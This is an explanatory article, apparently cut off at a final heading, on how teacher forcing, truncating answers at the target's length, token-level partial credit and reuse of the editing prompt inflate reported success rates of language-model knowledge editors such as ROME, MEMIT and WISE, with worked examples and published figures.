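# How evaluation methods overstate the success of knowledge edits in language models

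## What a knowledge edit is and how its success is scored

Knowledge editing, also known as model editing, is a family of methods for changing single facts in a large language model's output without retraining the model. A language model learns facts from its training text, so some are wrong from the start and others go out of date. Retraining a large model to correct a handful of them is too expensive. An editor is an algorithm that changes one fact by narrowly altering either the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or a component attached to the model. Published success rates for editors are often near 100%, but they fall sharply when researchers let the edited model answer questions as it would in ordinary use. Much of that gap comes from how researchers score an edit.

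### The edit

*MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. An edit is a pair of triples with the same subject and relation but different objects, written (*s*, *r*, *o* → *o\**). The edit should replace the old answer *o* with the new answer *o\**.

*PMET* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows a typical record from a test set. The subject is Watts Humphrey, the relation is the university he attended, the old object is Trinity College and the new object is the University of Michigan. The record also lists a reference answer, the Illinois Institute of Technology, which matches neither object. Such mismatches are common in editing research and do not harm the test, because researchers want to measure whether the model now gives the new object, whether or not it is true.

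Before a language model can process a triple, someone has to turn its subject and relation into a prompt, either a question ("What university did Watts Humphrey attend?") or the beginning of a sentence for the model to complete. Zhong and colleagues write one template by hand for each relation and insert the subject. The editor then works from this prompt and the new object. The prompt's wording matters in both the edit and the later test.

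### How a model produces an answer

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any sequence of tokens, the model computes how probable each token in the vocabulary is as the next one. Suppose that "University", "of" and "Michigan" are all single tokens, so that the new object is three tokens long. The probability of the whole answer is the product of three steps:

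P(University of Michigan | question) = P(University | question) × P(of | question, University) × P(Michigan | question, University of)

If the three factors are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, the answer as a whole has a probability of 0.27.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so generating text requires a rule for choosing among them. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, picks the most probable token, appends it to the input, and repeats until a stopping condition is met. If "Trinity" has a probability of 0.5 after the question and "University" has 0.3, the answer starts with "Trinity", and every later token is chosen with "Trinity" already in the input. An edit can therefore raise the probability of "University" substantially without changing the greedy answer.

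Greedy decoding is one form of free generation (autoregressive decoding), in which the model continues from its own earlier tokens, as it does in normal use. Other forms draw the next token at random according to the probabilities. Researchers who test edits mostly prefer greedy decoding, which removes this randomness from the score.

### The editors

The simplest way to edit a model is to fine-tune it for a few steps on the new fact alone. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant called FT-M, which masks the prompt and computes the training loss on the tokens of the new object. FT-M corrects an older variant that used only the prediction at the last position to raise the probability of every token in the answer.

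*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND, an editor that also starts from fine-tuning. MEND takes the gradient, the direction in which an ordinary training step would move the weights, and passes it through a small auxiliary network. The researchers train that network beforehand on example edits to output a weight change that installs the new object and disturbs unrelated answers as little as possible.

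*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a different method, ROME. It treats one feed-forward layer in the middle of the network as a memory that maps a key (the subject) to a value (what the model has stored about the subject). ROME computes a new value that makes the model predict the new object, then writes the key and this new value into the layer with one small change to its weight matrix. ROME inserts one fact at a time. MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), extends ROME to large batches of facts and spreads the change over several layers.

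GRACE and WISE are meant for long streams of edits. GRACE leaves the original weights unchanged and keeps a codebook of corrections, which it applies to the model's internal representations. WISE has a main memory for what the model learned in pretraining and a side memory for edited facts, and a router directs each query to one of them.

Retrieval editors store edits as text in a memory outside the model. In Zhong and colleagues' MeLLo, the model splits a question into subquestions and drafts an answer to each. A search component fetches the stored edit closest to each subquestion, and the model replaces its draft if the edit contradicts it. In the running example, the memory would hold a sentence such as "Watts Humphrey attended the University of Michigan". The language model itself doesn't change, so "the edited model" here means the model together with its memory.

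### Reliability, generalization and locality

Researchers judge all these editors by roughly the same three measures. Reliability, which many papers call efficacy, is the share of edits that count as successful on the prompt used for editing. In the example, the edited model should answer "University of Michigan" to "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?"

Generalization is the share of edits that also count as successful on a paraphrase of that prompt. In the Humphrey record, the paraphrase is "What university did Watts Humphrey take part in?" An edit that works for the first wording but fails for the second has tied the new answer to one wording, which is less than most people would mean by changing a fact.

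Locality, or specificity, is the share of unrelated facts that the edit leaves unchanged. To test this, the record includes a question about who played Desmond Doss's father in the film *Hacksaw Ridge*. The answer, Hugo Weaving, is unrelated to Humphrey, so the edit should not change it. Without such a measure, an editor that made the model answer "University of Michigan" to every question would look perfect.

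Papers use these terms differently. Mitchell and colleagues average reliability and generalization into one figure, "edit success", and measure locality by how much accuracy or fluency in prediction the model loses on other inputs. Li and colleagues use "reliability" to cover both efficacy and generalization. On one of their two test sets, Meng and colleagues report the edited model's accuracy on the unrelated question rather than the share of answers that stayed the same. If the model did not answer "Hugo Weaving" before the edit, it already got that question wrong, so low accuracy does not necessarily mean that the edit did damage.

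A larger gap is that the definitions of reliability and generalization both refer to edits that "count as successful" without specifying what counts. Two research groups can therefore report reliability for the same editor on the same model and mean quite different things by it.

### The test sets

Three datasets supply most of the edits. One is ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), a question-answering dataset that editing researchers adapted, and the Humphrey record comes from it. In the version that Mitchell and colleagues used, each question about an entity comes with a plausible alternative answer and with rephrasings made by back-translation, which means machine-translating the question into another language and back. Back-translation probably produced the odd phrase "take part in" a university.

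Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, which contains 21,919 records. Its edits install false statements to which the unedited model gives a low probability compared with the true ones, so an edit has to change the model's predictions to succeed. The prompts are sentences to complete, and a typical edit changes the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris. CounterFact also has stricter locality prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the old object is the right answer. After the Space Needle edit, for example, the model should still place other Seattle buildings in Seattle. Meng and colleagues added these prompts because an edit is most likely to wrongly change answers about subjects that resemble the edited one, and a randomly chosen question about a film would seldom reveal such errors.

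MQuAKE, a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, tests the consequences of an edit with multi-hop questions, which require chaining two or more facts. Its questions chain up to four facts from the knowledge base Wikidata. A two-hop question for the running example would be "In which state is the university that Watts Humphrey attended?" After the edit, the right answer is Michigan, although the edit doesn't mention a state. A model can pass on reliability and generalization and still get such questions wrong.

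### The choices in every test

After choosing an editor, a model and a dataset, a researcher still has to decide how to run the test. Yang and colleagues separate this into four choices: what prompt the model receives, how it produces its answer, where the answer is cut off, and how the answer is marked. The procedure common in editing research, which they call "editing evaluation", differs on all four from a standard protocol for question answering, which they call "real-world evaluation".

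| Choice | Usual editing test | Ordinary question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question alone | The question after a task instruction |
| Production of the answer | Teacher forcing | Free generation |
| Cut-off | At the length of the new object | At a natural stopping point |
| Marking | Match ratio | LLM judge |

In the editing test for reliability, the model receives the question "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?" alone, worded exactly as the editor received it. The ordinary protocol puts an instruction to answer before the question. This is a slight change, and real users vary their wording far more.

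In teacher forcing, the tester gives the model the correct preceding tokens before it predicts each token of the answer. In the Humphrey example, the model makes its first prediction after the question. Whatever it predicts, the tester supplies "University" before the second prediction and "University of" before the third. In free generation, the model continues from its own earlier tokens, so a wrong first token stays in the answer.

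The cut-off determines how much of the output is scored. The new object has three tokens, so the editing test covers only three tokens and leaves out whatever the model would have produced next. In the ordinary protocol, the model continues until it produces a full stop, a line break or an end-of-text token, and the grader scores the whole output.

The match ratio is the fraction of answer tokens that match the target position by position. An LLM judge is a second language model that receives the question, the target answer and the generated answer, and labels the generated answer correct or incorrect. For CounterFact, Meng and colleagues use the efficacy score, which is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. This score does not require the model to generate an answer, so there is no output to truncate or judge.

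These choices depend on one another. Teacher forcing yields as many predictions as the target has tokens, so it also fixes the answer's length. The match ratio needs two sequences of equal length, so a tester who lets the model decide when to stop must score the answer another way. If an editor does well in the left-hand column of the table and badly in the right-hand one, the two scores alone don't show which of the four changes was responsible. Finding the cause requires experiments that vary one choice and hold the others fixed, as far as these dependencies allow.

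Two of the four problems are more serious than the others. Yang and colleagues describe the bare prompt and the match ratio as oversimplifications, but they object more strongly to teacher forcing and the length-based cut-off, because both use the correct answer while the model is still being tested. Someone who asks a model where Watts Humphrey studied cannot give it the first two words of the answer or tell it that the answer will be three tokens long.

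A fifth choice is the test data and its labels, which are the answers the dataset lists as correct. When researchers test a single edit on its own prompt, the label is rarely in doubt, because the edit determines the right answer. Multi-hop questions are harder to label because the answer has to follow from every fact in the chain, and researchers often apply the edits from many test items to one model at the same time. Suppose such a batch contains the Humphrey edit and another item's edit that moves the University of Michigan to Ohio. The right answer to the question about the state is now Ohio. If the dataset still lists Michigan, a model that has taken up both edits is marked wrong, and a model in which the Ohio edit failed is marked correct.

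## Scoring an edit while feeding the model the correct answer

Teacher forcing began as a method for training language models. In *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens*, Cen, Liu and colleagues (2024) credit it to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser, and say that models learn faster when they train on the correct preceding tokens instead of their own predictions. Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, points out that the method also follows from the usual goal of training, which is to make the real text as probable as possible. That probability is a product, as it was for "University of Michigan", and each factor depends on the preceding real tokens.

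An edit test is meant to show what the model will produce when nobody supplies the answer, but teacher forcing supplies most of it. How much this distorts the score depends on whether the tester gives credit for partly correct answers.

### One forward pass

Suppose an editor changes a model's answer about where Watts Humphrey went to university from Trinity College to the University of California, Berkeley. Suppose the new object has five tokens: "University", "of", "California", a comma and "Berkeley". A teacher-forced test of reliability then has four steps.

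1. The tester joins the question and the new object into one sequence: "What university did Watts Humphrey attend? University of California, Berkeley".
2. The edited model processes this sequence in one forward pass, which is a single run of the network over the whole input. The pass yields a set of next-token probabilities at every position. Each set depends only on the tokens up to that position, so the model has no access to the token it is predicting.
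3. The tester takes the most probable token for each of the five answer positions. The prediction for "University" comes from the end of the question, the prediction for "of" comes from the position of "University", and so on.
4. The tester compares the five predictions with the five tokens of the new object and reports the match ratio.

Now suppose the edit has only partly worked. After the question, the edited model still gives "Trinity" a slightly higher probability than "University", so its first prediction is wrong. The tester supplies "University" anyway, and with that word in the input the model predicts "of" correctly. The remaining three predictions are also right, so the match ratio is 4/5.

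In free generation with greedy decoding, the same model picks "Trinity", appends it to the input and continues from there.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Match ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New object | University | of | California | , | Berkeley | |
| Teacher forcing | Trinity | of | California | , | Berkeley | 4/5 |
| Free generation | Trinity | College | in | Dublin | . | 0/5 |

Someone who asked this model the question would get the old answer, while the editing test would give the edit 80%.

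However, a match ratio of zero in free generation doesn't always mean the answer is wrong. If the model begins with "The University of California", the added "The" pushes every other token one place late, so none matches, although the answer is right so far. Teacher forcing would give a more accurate score of 4/5 here if the other predictions were correct.

### When the two tests agree

The two tests always agree on whether the whole answer is correct, so free generation is not the only one the tester can trust.

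Write *x* for the question and *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ for the tokens of the new object. Let *g*(context) be the token that the model considers most probable after a given context. The two tests produce these tokens at position *i*:

Teacher forcing: *t*ᵢ = *g*(*x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁)

Free generation: *f*ᵢ = *g*(*x*, *f*₁, …, *f*ᵢ₋₁)

The claim is that every *t*ᵢ equals *y*ᵢ if and only if every *f*ᵢ equals *y*ᵢ.

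Suppose first that all the teacher-forced predictions are correct. At position 1, both tests give the model only the question, so *f*₁ = *t*₁ = *y*₁. If free generation has produced the correct tokens up to position *i* − 1, its context at position *i* is identical to the teacher-forced context, so the model produces the same token, *f*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ. By induction, free generation reproduces the whole new object.

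Conversely, if free generation reproduces the new object, the model's own tokens are the correct tokens, so feeding it the correct ones changes nothing, and *t*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ at every position.

By the same argument, the model produces identical tokens in both tests up to and including its first error. In the example, it produces "Trinity" at position 1 in both tests, and the outputs differ only afterwards.

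The proof holds only for greedy decoding, not random sampling. Both tests must also use the same prompt and tokenize the text the same way. The result covers only the first *n* tokens, so it doesn't establish what the model would produce after "Berkeley".

Within those limits, a tester who counts an edit as successful only if every token matches gets the same score with teacher forcing as without it. The inflation comes from combining teacher forcing with partial credit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, rely on this equivalence without proving it. They describe whole-answer accuracy in one place as every answer token being ranked first at its position, and in another as the model generating exactly the right string. These are the same measure under greedy decoding.

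### The arithmetic of a five-token answer

Suppose again that the answer has five tokens, and that the model predicts each one correctly with probability 0.9 when given the correct preceding tokens, independently of its success at other positions. The expected match ratio under teacher forcing is 0.90.

For free generation, assume that every token after an error is wrong. The token at position *i* is then right only if the model has made no error up to that point, which has a probability of 0.9 to the power *i*. The expected match ratio is

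(0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 + 0.590) / 5 ≈ 0.74

The last of these terms, 0.59, is the probability that the whole answer is correct. The same edited model therefore scores 90%, 74% or 59%, depending on the test. With ten tokens instead of five, it scores 90%, 59% or 35%.

Assuming independence simplifies the calculation, but token errors in real answers are unlikely to be independent. Many universities could follow the question about Humphrey, whereas few words could plausibly follow "University of California,", so errors should be most common at the start of an answer. The next table keeps the average accuracy per token at 0.90 and changes only where the errors occur.

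| Accuracy with the correct preceding tokens | Match ratio, teacher forcing | Match ratio, free generation | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 at every position | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 at the first position, 1 afterwards | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 until the last position, 0.5 there | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

A teacher-forced match ratio of 0.90 is compatible with all three rows. If the errors fall on the first token, as in the second row, half of the edits fail completely in normal use.

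The other assumption, that everything after an error is wrong, is too pessimistic. Cen and colleagues give an example in which a model has to add 2,000 to three times 160,000 and writes 484000 instead of 482000. The answer is wrong, but only by one digit, and the digits after it are correct. Real match ratios in free generation should therefore be somewhat higher than this arithmetic predicts.

If the new object is a single token, teacher forcing has no effect because there is no earlier answer token to supply, so all three scores are equal. The inflation on a given dataset therefore depends on how many of its new objects are longer than one token. Yang and colleagues test editors on both ZsRE and CounterFact but don't report the lengths of the targets. The records quoted so far suggest that the lengths vary. "Paris", from CounterFact, is probably one token for most models, while "University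 of Michigan", from ZsRE, is at least three. The count also varies between models because their vocabularies differ.

### Credit without knowledge

Some answer tokens are easy to predict from the beginning of the answer. Liu and colleagues give the example of "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Once the tester has supplied "Massachusetts", a language model is likely to predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. If each word is one token, a model without any information about the person in the question can still score 3/4.

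Liu and colleagues measured this effect on an unedited model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They let it freely answer 2,000 of the ZsRE questions that researchers use to test locality, and GPT-5-nano judged that about 33% of its answers agreed with those in the dataset. They then scored the same model with teacher forcing, separately for the questions where its answer had agreed and those where it had not.

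| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, unedited | Tokens correct under teacher forcing | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Its free answer agreed with the dataset | 40.6% | 0.5% |
| Its free answer disagreed with the dataset | 37.6% | 0.0% |

In the left-hand column, the model got credit for almost as many tokens on questions it got wrong as on questions it got right, so the match ratio is a very weak indicator of whether it knew the answer.

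The right-hand column shows that whole-answer accuracy can be too low as well as too high. Even when the model's free answer was judged correct, it almost never matched the dataset's string from the first token on. A model that replies in a full sentence, or writes "MIT" where the dataset has the full name, fails this test. This matters more for locality than for reliability, because an edit is meant to install one particular string, while nobody has trained the model to word its unrelated answers as the dataset does.

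In a related experiment, Liu and colleagues report that the unedited model got 38.5% of tokens right overall on ZsRE's locality questions, but only 0.2% of whole answers. If errors were independent across tokens, these figures would imply answers roughly six or seven tokens long. Most models split an answer such as "Hugo Weaving" into fewer tokens than that, so the errors probably cluster, most likely at the first token.

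Correct one-token answers can account for at most 0.2 of the 38.5 points, because each one also counts as a correct whole answer. Nearly all of the credit on these questions must therefore come from longer answers that the model got partly right.

Efficacy has a similar floor. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of editors, the unedited model already scores 38.1% for efficacy on ZsRE. After 2,000 edits, WISE scores 40.6%, only 2.5 points higher, but a reader could easily take its score to mean that two edits in five succeeded. MEMIT scores 92.3% in the same comparison, so the measure can still separate a strong editor from a very weak one, but it makes the weak one look much better than it is.

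### The measured effect

Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of teacher forcing in an experiment on Llama-3-8b. They used 3,000 questions drawn at random from QAEdit, which they built from three established question-answering datasets (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA). They scored each editor once with teacher forcing and once with greedy free generation. In both cases they cut the output to the length of the new object and reported the match ratio, so only the source of the preceding tokens changed.

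The comparison used two prompts. One was the question alone, as the editor had received it. The other added the line "Please answer the question:" and labeled the question "Q:" and the place for the answer "A:".

| Editor | Bare question: teacher forcing | Bare question: free generation | With instruction: teacher forcing | With instruction: free generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.937 | 0.800 |
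| ROME | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.930 | 0.851 |
| MEMIT | 0.965 | 0.929 | 0.907 | 0.786 |
| GRACE | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.412 | 0.036 |
| WISE | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.838 | 0.592 |
| Average | 0.971 | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.613 |

With the bare question, teacher forcing makes little difference to most editors' scores. FT-M scores 1.000 in both tests, because a model that gets every token right under teacher forcing must also reproduce the answer in free generation. GRACE, ROME and MEMIT lose between 0.2 and 3.6 points without teacher forcing. WISE is the exception, falling from 0.908 to 0.765.

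The average loss of 4 points is small compared with the gap that Yang and colleagues set out to explain, a fall in reliability on QAEdit from about 96% to about 39%. Teacher forcing explains only a small part of that gap on the prompt that editing researchers normally use, at least for this model, and the cut-off has a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues nevertheless count teacher forcing among the main causes of overestimation.

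With the short instruction, the average loss grows to 19 points, and every editor's score falls. FT-M drops from 0.937 to 0.800. The likely reason is that the edit has made the new object very probable after one exact wording, and errors become more common when the wording changes slightly. Teacher forcing then corrects more errors, so it affects the score most when the edit is fragile, which is when a tester most needs an accurate score.

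GRACE shows how misleading a teacher-forced score can be. With the instruction, it gets 41% of the tokens right under teacher forcing but less than 4% in free generation. Yang and colleagues attribute its decline to weak generalization. The 41% is close to what Liu and colleagues' unedited model scored, although they used different questions and a different version of Llama 3. It seems likely that GRACE's stored correction mostly failed to apply to the new wording, and that the remaining score came from easy tokens.

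Teacher forcing can also change how editors rank. With the instruction, FT-M is slightly ahead of ROME under teacher forcing (0.937 against 0.930), but ROME is clearly ahead in free generation (0.851 against 0.800). With 3,000 questions, the sampling error of each score is at most about one point, so ROME's 5-point lead is unlikely to be chance. The order may change because FT-M's errors come earlier in the answer, where they do more damage, but the averages alone aren't enough to confirm this.

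Yang and colleagues explain the losses by error propagation, in which one wrong token leads to others. Many researchers have worried that, in general, models trained only on correct contexts do badly when they must continue from their own mistakes, a problem known as exposure bias, but Schmidt notes that attempts to measure it directly had found no significant effects by 2019. The losses in the table don't depend on whether exposure bias is a real problem, because even a model that handled its own mistakes sensibly would continue "Trinity" with "College", and a position-by-position comparison with "University of California, Berkeley" would mark that wrong.

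### How the practice spread

Published papers and code document the spread of teacher-forced scoring better than its origin. MEND's lead author put a demo on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, and the demo's scoring file contains a test for ZsRE. The test compares the most probable token at each position before and after the edit. But it measures locality rather than the edit's success, and it counts an answer as retained only if every position matches.

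Liu and colleagues cite the MEMIT paper for the practice of comparing an edited model's tokens with a fixed correct answer. The earlier ROME paper used the efficacy score for its own dataset, CounterFact. Yang and colleagues take the whole editing test, including teacher forcing and the match ratio, from a 2023 paper by Yao and colleagues and from the WISE paper.

The clearest evidence concerns EasyEdit, an open-source toolkit that lets researchers run many editors through the same code. ZJUNLP, the group that maintains it, describes the scoring in a documentation page, *Evaluate*. For both reliability and generalization, the documented function finds the most probable token at each position, compares it with the correct one and returns the mean accuracy, which is the match ratio and gives partial credit. The toolkit also averages over positions for locality, where the MEND demo required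 a complete match.

EasyEdit's developers have since acknowledged the issue. The 4 March 2025 entry in the toolkit's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, refers to "the original token-level teacher-forcing paradigm" and adds Yang and colleagues' procedure as an alternative. Yang and colleagues had used EasyEdit to run all six editors they tested. A default in a shared toolkit can spread quickly, because researchers who want comparable results have good reason to keep it.

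Liu and colleagues observe that researchers could apply whole-answer accuracy, a stricter measure, to both ZsRE and CounterFact but rarely do. They suspect this is because every method scores so low on it.

### Teacher forcing as a diagnostic

Yang and colleagues conclude that researchers should avoid teacher forcing in testing. This rule is sound for the match ratio but goes too far when applied to the forward pass itself.

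Teacher forcing processes the question and all the tokens of the new object in one forward pass, while free generation has to produce the tokens one after another. The difference in time adds up over thousands of edits. Because of the equivalence, the single pass also shows whether greedy decoding would reproduce the new object exactly. For this, the tester needs to count an edit as successful only when every token of the new object matches.

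The pass also locates the first error, which is useful to anyone developing an editing method. An edit that fails only at "Berkeley" has nearly worked, and probably needs a different remedy from one that fails at "University", which has not displaced the old answer. The match ratio in free generation is at least the number of correct tokens before the first error divided by the length of the answer, since both tests produce the same tokens up to that point. For the Humphrey example this minimum is 0/5, which describes the edit much better than 4/5.

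If researchers report the ordinary teacher-forced match ratio, they should also report the unedited model's score on the same prompts. A reader who sees only a score of 41% can't tell that the model already scored 38% before the edit.

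## Cutting the answer short, partial credit and repeated prompts

With the prompt that editing researchers normally use, teacher forcing adds about 4 points to the average reliability score, out of a gap of almost 60. The rest must come from where the tester cuts off the answer, how the tester marks it, and how closely the test prompt matches the editing prompt. Yang and colleagues varied each of these on Llama-3-8b with the same 3,000 QAEdit questions, applying every edit separately to the original model.

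### The cut-off

Even without teacher forcing, a tester can stop the model at the length of the new object. *HoReN* (2026), which introduces an editor for long streams of edits, lets the edited model generate freely, but only for as many tokens as the target has, and uses the match ratio as the score. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) puts targets at fewer than five tokens in most editing datasets, so the grader sees a few words at most.

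Greedy decoding produces the same first tokens whether the tester reads three of them or thirty, so the full output begins with the truncated one (unless the model stops early). If the full output gets a lower mark than the truncated one, the reason must be in the text after the cut.

To measure this, Yang and colleagues let each edited model generate freely and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the LLM judge. The judge marked each output both cut to the target answer's length and up to a natural stopping point.

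| Editor | Bare question: target length | Bare question: natural stop | With instruction: target length | With instruction: natural stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.000 | 0.202 | 0.751 | 0.528 |
| ROME | 0.954 | 0.478 | 0.783 | 0.556 |
| MEMIT | 0.886 | 0.461 | 0.704 | 0.529 |
| GRACE | 0.992 | 0.301 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| WISE | 0.700 | 0.046 | 0.482 | 0.108 |
| Average | 0.906 | 0.298 | 0.545 | 0.344 |

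With the bare question, the average falls by 61 points, about fifteen times the effect of teacher forcing on the same prompt. FT-M drops from a perfect score to one success in five. With the instruction, the average falls by 20 points, and GRACE's score can barely fall because it was already close to zero.

Yang and colleagues compared the text before and after the cut and give an example of each of three problems.

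| Problem | Question | New object | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics? | Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen | The name, over and over |
| Irrelevant text | Who was the first lady nominated member of the Rajya Sabha? | Mary Kom | "Mary Kom is the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics" |
| False text | When does April Fools' Day end at noon? | April 1st | "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" |

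These failures are quite different. In the Nobel Prize example, the model gives the new answer and then keeps writing. In the April Fools' example, the full sentence gives April 2nd as the end, so cutting it short turns a wrong answer into a right one. The Mary Kom example is harder to classify. The question is about the upper house of India's parliament, and the output is a sentence about boxing that happens to begin with the right name. Someone who asked the question would probably not think the model had answered it.

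Cutting an answer at the target's length can also make a score too low. If the new object is "University of California, Berkeley" and the model begins its answer with "The", the cut removes "Berkeley", and a judge who sees only "The University of California," could reasonably mark the answer incomplete. The losses in the table are therefore net figures. Without the cut, some answers fail because of the text that follows them, and a few may pass because the judge sees the whole answer.

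Natural stopping has a flaw too, since it can end an answer early. Yang and colleagues list the full stop among their stop tokens, which, applied literally, would cut off the answer "J. R. R. Tolkien" after the first initial. The effect on their scores is probably small, but it depends on how many QAEdit answers contain a full stop.

### Credit for partly correct answers

In the Humphrey example, a model that would have given the old answer scored 4/5, mainly because the tester supplied the correct tokens. To isolate the effect of the match ratio, Yang and colleagues used free generation throughout, cut every output at the target's length, and scored the same answers by match ratio, by LLM judge and by exact match, which requires the whole answer to be identical to the target. These are the scores with the instruction:

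| Editor | Match ratio | LLM judge | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 0.800 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| ROME | 0.851 | 0.789 | 0.783 |
| MEMIT | 0.786 | 0.707 | 0.704 |
| GRACE | 0.036 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| WISE | 0.592 | 0.482 | 0.460 |
| Average | 0.613 | 0.546 | 0.534 |

Replacing the match ratio with the judge lowers the score by 7 points on average. With the bare question, the drop is less than 3 points, from 0.931 to 0.906, because there are fewer wrong answers that could receive partial credit.

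The credit that a failed answer earns can be worked out from the first and last columns. If *E* is the share of exact matches and *c* is the average match ratio of all the other answers, then

match ratio = *E* + (1 − *E*) × *c*

For ROME, 0.851 = 0.783 + 0.217 × *c*, where *c* is the average credit given to an answer that doesn't exactly match the target. So *c* is about 0.31 for ROME, and about 0.24 for WISE. The inflation is modest for ROME only because most of its answers are exact. Partial credit raises the score more for an editor with many inexact answers, unless those answers share no tokens with the target, as is mostly the case for GRACE.

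Exact match understates success because it also rejects correct answers that are worded differently. On the bare question, the judge accepts 95.4% of ROME's answers, while exact match accepts 90.3%. GRACE's scores on the bare question are odd, with a match ratio of 0.996 but an exact-match score of only 0.900. If a tenth of the answers each had at least one wrong token but together lowered the match ratio by only 0.004, those answers would have to average about 25 tokens. QAEdit's answers are much shorter than that, so exact match must be rejecting some of them for reasons other than wrong tokens, perhaps spacing or punctuation.

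The two experiments also give slightly different judge's scores for the same setup, with the instruction and the cut at the target's length. ROME and MEMIT score 0.789 and 0.707 in the comparison of metrics, but 0.783 and 0.704 in the comparison of cut-offs. The second pair is identical to the exact-match scores, which suggests a copying error. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

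Partial credit is also a problem for models that don't write from left to right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests edits on LLaDA, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps. The paper finds that individual tokens of the new object appear anywhere in the output more often than the complete object does. This holds at every target length, and the gap widens as the target gets longer. A score that counts tokens therefore overstates an editor's success most on long answers, which are the hardest to produce in full.

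### Testing on the editing prompt

The short instruction that Yang and colleagues put before the question also shows how much a score depends on repeating the editing prompt. Adding it lowered the scores of ROME, MEMIT, FT-M and WISE by between 5.5 and 7 points each, and GRACE's from 0.998 to 0.412, even though teacher forcing, the cut-off and the match ratio were unchanged. Yang and colleagues note that an instruction of this kind usually improves the unedited Llama-3-8b's results, so it makes the prompt harder only for the edit.

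GRACE is so fragile because of how it decides when to apply a correction. It stores each edit under a key in the space of the model's internal representations and applies the correction only to prompts that fall within a certain radius of that key. *WISE* (2024), which introduced the editor of that name, reports that GRACE shrinks these radii whenever two keys overlap, so that after many edits they are too small to cover a paraphrase. This shrinking can't fully explain the result here, because Yang and colleagues made one edit at a time, so no second key could overlap with the first. The original radius must already have been too small to cover the same question with a short instruction in front of it.

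Reliability on the exact editing prompt is still worth measuring, because an edit that fails there has failed completely, but readers can mistake it for an estimate of success in use. Generalization is supposed to provide that estimate, but its paraphrases are usually bare questions too, and they change the wording of the question rather than the text around it. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) reports both reliability and generalization with and without a question-answering context, which shows how much an edit's success depends on that context.

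A prompt can also stay close to the original wording but reverse its meaning. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) criticizes the field for testing edits without negative examples, and proposes negated prompts and fact-checking questions. If an edit has only tied the words "Watts Humphrey", "university" and "attend" to "University of Michigan", the model may give that answer even when asked which university he did not attend. The paper concludes that the reported success of even the strongest editing methods often comes from such shortcuts. Neither the usual editing test nor the instruction used by Yang and colleagues would detect them.

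### From the editing test to ordinary use, step by step

The experiments use the same model and questions, so the next table can link their results in sequence. It starts with the usual editing test and changes one choice at a time until the test matches ordinary question answering.

| Test | ROME | Change (points) | WISE | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 0.985 | | 0.908 | |
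| Add an instruction | 0.930 | −5.5 | 0.838 | −7.0 |
| Generate freely | 0.851 | −7.9 | 0.592 | −24.6 |
| Use an LLM judge | 0.783 | −6.8 | 0.482 | −11.0 |
| Stop naturally | 0.556 | −22.7 | 0.108 | −37.4 |

Letting the model stop naturally lowers both editors' scores more than any other change. It accounts for about half of the total drop, which is 43 points for ROME and 80 for WISE.

However, the change from each choice depends on the changes made before it. The same data can also be analyzed in another order, with the instruction last.

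| Test | ROME | Change (points) | WISE | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 0.985 | | 0.908 | |
| Generate freely | 0.967 | −1.8 | 0.765 | −14.3 |
| Use an LLM judge | 0.954 | −1.3 | 0.700 | −6.5 |
| Stop naturally | 0.478 | −47.6 | 0.046 | −65.4 |
| Add an instruction | 0.556 | +7.8 | 0.108 | +6.2 |

The starting and final scores are the same in both orders, but the instruction now raises both scores instead of lowering them. Free generation lowers ROME's score by 1.8 points in this order and 7.9 in the other. Attributing 5.5 points of ROME's inflation to prompt mismatch and 7.9 to teacher forcing is therefore correct only for the other order. The cut-off has the largest effect in both orders, although its effect on ROME doubles in this one.

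The final scores are also less certain than three decimal places suggest. In their main results, Yang and colleagues give ROME 0.691 on all 10,467 eligible QAEdit questions, apparently under the same conditions as the last row of the table. Sampling error on 3,000 questions is about one point, too small to explain a difference of more than 13. MEMIT shows a similar difference (0.649 against 0.529), while FT-M and WISE differ by only 1 to 3 points. The reason is unclear, but natural stopping could lower ROME's score by considerably less than the table implies.

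### Failure to stop or failure to learn

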